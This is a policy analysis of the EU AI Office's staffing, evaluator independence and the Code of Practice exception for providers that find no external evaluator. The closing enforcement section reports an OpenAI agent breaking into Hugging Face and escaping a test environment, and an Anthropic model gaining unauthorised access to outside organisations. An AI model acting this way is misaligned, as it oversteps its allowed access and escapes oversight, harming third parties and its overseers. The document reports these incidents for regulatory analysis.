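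The network invited people to submit recent evaluations of systemic risk for its second workshop, held in Brussels on 28 April 2025. Reviewers judged the submissions against draft criteria for how demanding an evaluation should be, and participants then discussed the criteria. This gave the AI Office a way to compare evaluators' work before it had the power to enforce the Act.

The European Commission counts an individual or organisation as a member of the network if it took part in either workshop and agreed to join. The network is therefore a useful list of people to contact, but a signatory would still have to check each member's expertise, security and independence. The AI Office could make the list more useful by recording which risks each member has tested for and whether it has staff available.

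The other group is the scientific panel, whose 60 experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and most work at universities. According to the European Commission, their expertise includes capability evaluation, cyber offence and measuring computing power. The panel first met in the summer of 2026. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, on whether models' reasoning can still be monitored, and on the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves.

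In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) aimed for one to three from each EU country, as long as suitable candidates applied. Of the 60 members, 47 are citizens of EU countries, and every EU country has at least one. The others include two Americans, two Britons and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Citizenship is a poor guide to where these people work. Marius Hobbhahn is German and co-founded Apollo Research in London. Hjalmar Wijk is Swedish and has worked at METR in California. Adam Gleave is British and co-founded FAR.AI in the United States. Europe has produced more specialists in testing frontier models than its organisations employ, so some might return if the jobs existed.

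The panel gives the AI Office advice that few regulators can match, and the Commission may directly appoint panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf. But the 60 members are part-time advisers with jobs elsewhere, so they can't do as much testing as 60 full-time evaluators. A professor might help design a test in a few days but could hardly spend 20 business days running one for each new model.

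### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office's total staff grew by about a third in a year. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at more than 125 in autumn 2025, and the news site Forkast put it at roughly 165 by late 2026.

The unit that deals with the most advanced models has hardly changed in size:

- Before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Pisonero Hernández reports.
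- On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.
- In late September, the New York Times counted about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The small differences may come from how each source counted or from people leaving. By any of these figures, the unit has about 40 of the 100 staff that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted. The AI Office as a whole is much closer to their target of 200.

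Other staffing targets are higher or set for later years. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people, according to Transformer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the civil society organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. According to the same article, the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even thinner than the AI Office's own unit.

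The AI Office is hiring, but that does not necessarily mean it will have more people who can test frontier models. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that, as of 31 July 2026, the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Some of them may handle complaints and information requests, since the office also enforces rules on chatbots and deepfakes. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that an earlier plan to recruit 53 people was meant to help the office centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision.

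**Hiring.** Transformer attributes the slow growth partly to pay. In autumn 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. METR's lowest salary for a cyberforensics specialist in 2026 was more than three times the top of that range. Rigid EU pay scales leave managers little room to offer more.

Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, when enforcement began in August 2026. His work will include model testing. The page listing the panel's members still included him in November.

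Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to recruit from all 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of interface, the policy institute where Soder works, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of the best people move to the United States or to hubs such as London and Paris. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical, more than twice the size of the AI Office's entire safety unit. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

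The tender partly gets around these limits. The AI Office could not employ an American biosecurity expert, and could not match METR's pay even if it could hire one, but it can pay SecureBio for the expert's work. The AI Office loses some of the knowledge when the contract ends, so it needs enough skilled staff of its own to understand its contractors' tests and run them again later.

The AI Office has recruited some experienced people. Transformer names Jan Brauner from Oxford and the RAND Corporation, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. At least two of the Office's staff moved in the other direction in 2025.

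In July 2025 the AI Office and two other members of the international network of AI institutes ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Office can therefore run fairly complex tests itself. But the exercise was mainly a way for governments to compare methods, and it gives little indication of how the AI Office would cope with an unreleased model and a provider that disputed its findings.

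The AI Office's staff also do research on evaluation. In February 2026 *Science* published a paper by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre on how evaluations can give useful information about risk without overburdening providers, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The paper grew out of the network's April 2025 workshop, and the Commission notes that its nine AI Office authors wrote in a personal capacity. The stricter the AI Office is about what counts as enough testing, the more evaluators each test will need.

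If half of the unit's 36 people formed three testing teams of six, each working at the pace assumed earlier, they could complete about 33 engagements a year, a little over a quarter of the 120 in the worked example. The other 18 would have to read every signatory's reports, follow up serious incidents, advise on which models fall under the rules, and prepare any case that might end in a fine. The AI Office will probably test a few models in depth and rely on providers' evaluators for the rest.

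### Working for both the AI Office and providers

With so few specialists, it matters whether a group that works for the AI Office can also work for providers. Under the Code it generally can, because a contract with the Commission does not make it dependent on a signatory. Three years of public income may even make it easier for an evaluator to withstand losing a developer as a client.

Going from a provider to the Commission is harder. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how the Commission judges the independence of experts it appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. It considers three things:

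1. whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider;
2. whether the Commission has appointed the expert to evaluate models before;
3. whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission has to take these into account, but none automatically disqualifies an expert. A provider can object to an appointment, and the Commission can end an appointment if changes in the expert's circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence. The reference to any other provider could matter a great deal in a small field, because an evaluator that had worked only for Anthropic might still have to explain that contract before testing a Mistral model for the Commission.

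The second factor is ambiguous because the regulation does not say whether an earlier appointment counts for or against an expert. The Commission may worry that an expert who relies on it for repeated work will try to please it, much as an evaluator might try to please a developer. If so, the Commission could hesitate to reappoint the evaluators with the most experience of testing for it.

SecureBio and FAR.AI are the only private organisations with a record of testing unreleased models for biological risk. Both belong to the lot 1 consortium, and both worked on GPT-5 only months before they announced their selection. Signatories would lose both groups if the AI Office barred its contractors from working for providers, and the AI Office would lose them as contractors if it refused to use anyone who had recently worked for a provider.

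The AI Office could avoid most of this with a narrower rule. Contractors could not test a company's models for the AI Office if that company had hired them in the past year, but they could still test other companies' models. With so few providers, it would be simple to check who had worked for whom. The rule would be hardest to apply to an organisation such as METR, which wants to work with several leading developers at once.

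Contractors' knowledge of the private tests creates a separate problem. A provider might hire FAR.AI partly in the hope of learning what the regulator will look for, and a contractor might unconsciously design its own tests along the same lines. The AI Office would then lose an independent check, even if the contractor kept the private tests confidential.

Members of the scientific panel face a stricter condition on paper. The call for members required them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models when they applied and throughout their term. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and METR had all tested GPT-5 before the panel first met, and the Commission appointed people who had founded or worked for them. The Commission therefore seems not to treat testing a provider's model as dependence on that provider. It publishes panel members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can judge their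 independence.

The AI Office can also have contractors build the tests and its own staff run them on a provider's model, so that nobody with a recent contract handles the results. The Commission would then not need to appoint anyone from outside, but the 36 to 40 people in the safety unit would have to run every such test.

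## What happens when no qualified evaluator can be appointed

A signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator may still release its model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks. The Code doesn't define an early search or specify how much weight to give the uncertainty. The AI Office can question the signatory's account and test the model itself, but it may not hear of a failed search until the model reaches the market.

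### The exception step by step

The exception in Appendix 3.5, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, works as follows:

1. **Early search.** The signatory looks for evaluators early. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example, so another method, such as writing to every known evaluator, could also count.
2. **Prompt notice.** It promptly notifies the evaluators it has identified, which gives them a chance to free up staff.
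3. **Failure.** Despite both efforts, it does not manage to appoint an adequately qualified independent evaluator.
4. **Extra uncertainty.** It takes the lack of outside testing into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. **Explanation.** It justifies its use of the exception in its Model Report, the document that tells the AI Office how it assessed the model.

A failed search for a qualified evaluator therefore doesn't determine whether the company may release the model. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a signatory sets its risk limits in advance, usually as levels of dangerous ability, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for errors in the assessment, such as tests that did not draw out the model's full ability. Outside evaluators help to catch such errors, so a company without them should need a wider margin.

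Suppose a company decides that a model poses an unacceptable biological risk once it can solve half of a set of difficult laboratory problems. Its own testers find that the model solves 38 per cent. The company adds 8 points because the testers may have missed some of the model's ability, which brings the total to 46 per cent, still within the limit. If it adds another 5 points because no outside evaluator has checked the result, the total is 51 per cent. The company must then strengthen its safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and assess the risk again.

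These numbers are invented, and the Code does not specify how large the extra allowance must be. A company that added 2 points instead of 5 could release the same model.

The Model Report gives the AI Office most of what it needs to check such a decision. A signatory that used no outside evaluator has to include:

- a justification of how it met the conditions for going without one;
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
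- the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The Code does not list the evidence that should support the justification. Signatories must, however, keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. A careful company would keep the text and dates of its call for evaluators, the names of those it contacted, and their replies.

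The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the day of release. It may let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the report up to 15 business days late, if the signatory provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including any input from outside evaluators. It need not justify the absence of outside evaluators. For a model released on 1 March 2027, that justification could arrive as late as 22 March.

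The exception does not affect evaluators' access after release, so a group that was too busy in February could study the model in April. The Code does not require the company to commission the missing test later, but the company may have to search for an evaluator again when it next updates its Model Report, because the update is based on a full risk assessment.

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. Under the Code, the AI Office "may provide support or resources", so these companies have no right to either. Useful help could include introductions to evaluators, tests the AI Office already owns, or money. These companies may also write a less detailed Model Report, but they must meet the same conditions as Google to use the exception. They are the most likely to need the exception because they have fewer contacts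 among evaluators and less money to offer.

### A timeline for a release in March 2027

A company that wants to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027 could open a call for evaluators on 4 January and close it on 29 January, after 20 business days. Testing could then run for another 20 business days, from 1 to 26 February. That schedule leaves no time to choose an evaluator, agree a contract or set up access. The results would arrive on the Friday before the launch, too late to influence a serious decision about risk.

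The table compares this minimum with a more realistic schedule. The figures for the call and the testing come from the Code, and the other durations are assumptions.

| Step | Business days | Minimum schedule | Realistic schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public call | 20 | 4–29 January | 9 November–4 December 2026 |
| Choosing evaluators | 5 | No time | 7–11 December |
| Contracts, vetting and access | 15 | No time | 14 December–15 January, with a two-week break |
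| Testing | 20 | 1–26 February | 18 January–12 February |
| Studying results, deciding on the risk and writing the report | 10 | No time | 15–26 February |
| Release | – | 1 March | 1 March |

The realistic schedule takes 70 working days instead of 40, and the call opens almost four months before release. A company can start that early because evaluators can say whether they are interested before the model is finished. Opening the call at about the time the company notifies the Commission that the model will cross the computing threshold would usually leave enough time.

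A company could shorten the process by keeping a standing list of evaluators who have already passed its checks and agreed on terms. Appendix 3.5 does not explicitly require a separate public call for each model. But if everyone on the list were busy, a company that had not also looked for new evaluators would have a weaker claim to the exception.

### How the rule arose

The exception is a compromise between providers that wanted outside testing to be voluntary and groups that wanted it to be mandatory. The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in November 2024, asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It had no exception for providers that could not find a qualified evaluator, although the wider measure applied "as appropriate", especially to the most severe risks. The drafters asked readers how the Code should account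 for the industry's "current immaturity", and whether the AI Office could help providers, particularly small ones, arrange assessments.

The exception first appeared a month later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A company did not need them if it could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market and if it had the expertise and information to assess the risk itself. If a company that needed assessors searched in good faith and found none, it could rely on its internal assessment and explain why in its report.

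The drafters explained their reasons in a note: providers had called the field nascent and worried that outside assessment would turn into official approval before release, while other respondents strongly favoured mandatory testing. In the draft, they also promised a list of assessors recognised by the AI Office, which would have made the exception easier to police because a company could hardly say that it knew of no qualified evaluators. The final Code has no list, though the AI Office's plan to score evaluators could lead to something similar.

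The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made outside assessment the default for every model not "sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes since the previous draft that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment. But WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that the draft still left significant room to exempt companies because of their internal expertise or because a model was similar to one already judged safe.

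The drafters met half of WITNESS's objection in the final Code of July 2025. Companies can no longer skip external evaluation because they have internal expertise, but similarly safe models are still exempt. The final Code is also stricter with companies that search for a qualified evaluator and find none. The second draft let them rely on their own assessment, but they must now count the missing test as added uncertainty. The Code's example of a search is a 20-day call, close to the four-week search that Soder and Oueslati proposed in March.

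The final duty is narrower than the third draft's in another respect. It requires outside evaluators to carry out model evaluations, whereas the draft asked for independent assessments of the systemic risk as a whole. This reduces the work per model and should make an evaluator easier to find, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to review its overall judgement about risk.

### Hard cases

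A company might open its call on 9 November, write to every private evaluator with a record of testing unreleased models, and learn that none of them has anyone free until April. The exception seems to apply, because its wording covers a failure to appoint for any reason, and Appendix 3.5 doesn't require the company to postpone the launch. However, the Code says that signatories should interpret all its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The AI Office could reasonably ask why the company did not wait a month.

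The response should depend on how close the model is to a danger level. Delaying a model that is far below every such level would gain little. If a model is close to a danger level, properly accounting for uncertainty might make its risk unacceptable, and the company would then have to add safeguards or wait. The AI Office could also ask whether the company had looked beyond the best-known evaluators, for instance by contacting members of the Network of Evaluators or encouraging two partly qualified groups to work together.

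It is harder to judge whether the exception applies when evaluators reject the company's terms. If a company offers evaluators five days with the model, or insists on approving what they publish, several may refuse. Read literally, the exception still applies, since its only conditions are an early search and prompt notice. But the same appendix obliges signatories to provide adequate time, access and information, and the rules on Model Reports assume that evaluators control the publication of their findings. A company that offers less than this has therefore not made a real attempt to appoint evaluators under the Code.

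A company can turn down an evaluator that refuses to protect confidential information and keep searching, because such an evaluator is not adequately qualified. It is less clear when a company can turn one down over price, because the Code doesn't say how much a company should be willing to pay. A fee of €500,000 might be reasonable for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training but unaffordable for a start-up. The AI Office would have to consider the company's means, and a small company that can't afford the only available evaluator should ask the AI Office for help before it uses the exception.

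A company may also find evaluators for three of the four specified risks but none for harmful manipulation, where they are scarcest. Appendix 3.5 applies the outside testing requirement to each systemic risk, so the sensible reading is that the three evaluations go ahead and the exception covers only the fourth. But under the reporting rule, a company must justify the lack of outside evaluators only if none took part at all, so a company with evaluators for three risks could argue that it need not explain the gap.

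The company would still have to defend its judgement that the manipulation risk is acceptable, and the AI Office could ask about the missing test. A short explanation for each risk would be safer for the company and would show the AI Office which specialists are in short supply.

The clearest case is a search that starts too late. A company that opens a 20-day call on 1 February for a release on 1 March would get its answers on the last working day before launch, too late for even a perfect candidate to test the model. The Code doesn't say how early a search must be, but a search can hardly count as early if it leaves no time for testing. By that standard, a 20-day call for a 1 March release would have to open by 4 January at the latest, and a realistic deadline is weeks earlier.

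A company can also make a timely search late by moving its release forward. A call that opens on 1 February leaves enough time for a release in May. If the company then moves the launch to 1 March to answer a competitor, it has chosen to give up the testing period and should not benefit from the exception.

### A fair allowance or an easy way out

The argument for the exception is that a company cannot ensure that qualified evaluators exist or will accept its work. Without the exception, a few private organisations could block a release by declining the work, or charge whatever they wanted for it. This would resemble the pre-approval that providers feared during the drafting, except that evaluators would decide instead of an authority. The Code is also voluntary, so signatories that could not meet the requirement might leave. Their models would then face no agreed standard for outside testing.

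The argument against it is that a company can benefit when its search for an evaluator fails. A failed search spares the company the expense of a contract, the time its engineers would have spent helping the evaluators, and the risk of an embarrassing finding shortly before launch. The company runs the search and judges the result itself, and the regulator sees the explanation only afterwards. The company could make the search fail without lying, by posting its call where few evaluators would see it, running it through August, demanding an unusual security certificate, or offering no pay.

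A company that uses the exception gets these savings, but it has to accept a wider safety margin and will probably attract the regulator's attention. How much this deters companies depends on how seriously the AI Office takes the margin. If they can satisfy the rule with a sentence about uncertainty, using the exception has almost no downside.

The largest developers would find it difficult to claim falsely that no qualified evaluator was available. OpenAI already has agreements with four outside groups that study loss of control, so it could not easily make that claim for that risk. The claim would be much more believable for harmful manipulation or nuclear weapons, or from a small company that no evaluator has heard of, and in those cases the shortage may well be real.

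The AI Office could check most companies' claims to have sought an evaluator with little effort. Few organisations test unreleased models, so an official could email each one to ask whether the company had contacted it, when, and on what terms. An evaluator hoping for future work might hesitate to contradict a potential client, but a dated invitation is harder to dispute than an opinion about the company's effort.

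The public will find it much harder to tell whether a company has used the exception. Signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the Code does not expressly require it to mention a failed search for an evaluator. The Code also does not commit the AI Office to publishing how often companies use the exception.

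Independent comparisons can only partly fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the practices of eight developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, which have not signed the Code, with the Code's rules on evaluators. If such a comparison finds no outside test for a model, the developer may have used the exception, relied on the exemption for similarly safe models, or commissioned a confidential test. A developer that has not signed the Code may also have chosen not to commission one.

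### What the Commission can do

The Code has no penalties of its own. If the AI Office doubts that a company really tried to find an evaluator, the Commission can use four powers in the AI Act:

- **Article 91, information.** The Commission can demand documents and answers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine.
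- **Article 92, evaluation.** The AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can do this with its own staff or with experts the Commission appoints, and the provider has to give access.
- **Article 93, measures.** The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
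- **Article 101, fines.** For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is the fixed €15 million. For larger ones it is 3 per cent of turnover.

If the AI Office doubted a company's use of the exception, it would probably start by asking questions under Article 91. It could request the company's call for evaluators, the list of those contacted, the terms offered and the replies. It could also ask for more samples from the company's own tests, which the Code obliges signatories to supply on request. If the answers did not settle whether the model was safe enough, the AI Office could run the missing test itself under Article 92.

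If every qualified evaluator were too busy to work for the company, the Commission would also struggle to appoint one for that test, and its own safety unit has only about 40 staff. Contractors are building private tests for the AI Office, which would help it act faster. Even so, customers would probably be using the model by the time the results came in.

The Commission would find it hard to justify fining a company only for a poor search for an evaluator, because Article 55 doesn't specify who must test a model. It would have to show that the company had failed in one of the article's duties, such as state-of-the-art evaluation, and the lack of an outside test would be part of the evidence. Misleading answers would be easier to punish, because Article 101 covers incorrect or incomplete replies to an information request.

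Even without a fine, a signatory that misused the exception could no longer point to the Code as proof that its evaluations were adequate. It would have to justify them in other ways, as companies that never signed must do. Those companies cannot use the exception, but they could describe a failed search for a qualified evaluator when they explain how their own testing compares with the Code's.

### Enforcement since August 2026

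The Commission has already used its power to demand information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in dealings with regulators. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

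Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week. She would not name the companies but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked about cybersecurity and how much access developers give external evaluators. It also asked what developers do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Borak (2026), reporting for the regulatory news service MLex, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests. Euractiv gives the same figure for questions about copyright. Virkkunen said that the safety questions did not go to every provider, partly because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. Therefore, probably well below 30 companies had to describe their outside testing.

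On 11 September, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

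Virkkunen gave more details in October at an AI summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen again listed external evaluation among the subjects of the requests, so these may be the August requests.

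Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment, while many of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market. But Article 55 also covers systemic risks from a model's development, which supports reading the Act more broadly. The question also matters for evaluators, because embedded evaluation focuses on what models do inside a company before release.

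The AI Office could learn from the companies' answers whether evaluators now get the time and access that the Code describes, and whether any company has gone without evaluators. If the answers are as inadequate as the voluntary documents, the AI Office will have grounds to evaluate a model itself under Article 92.
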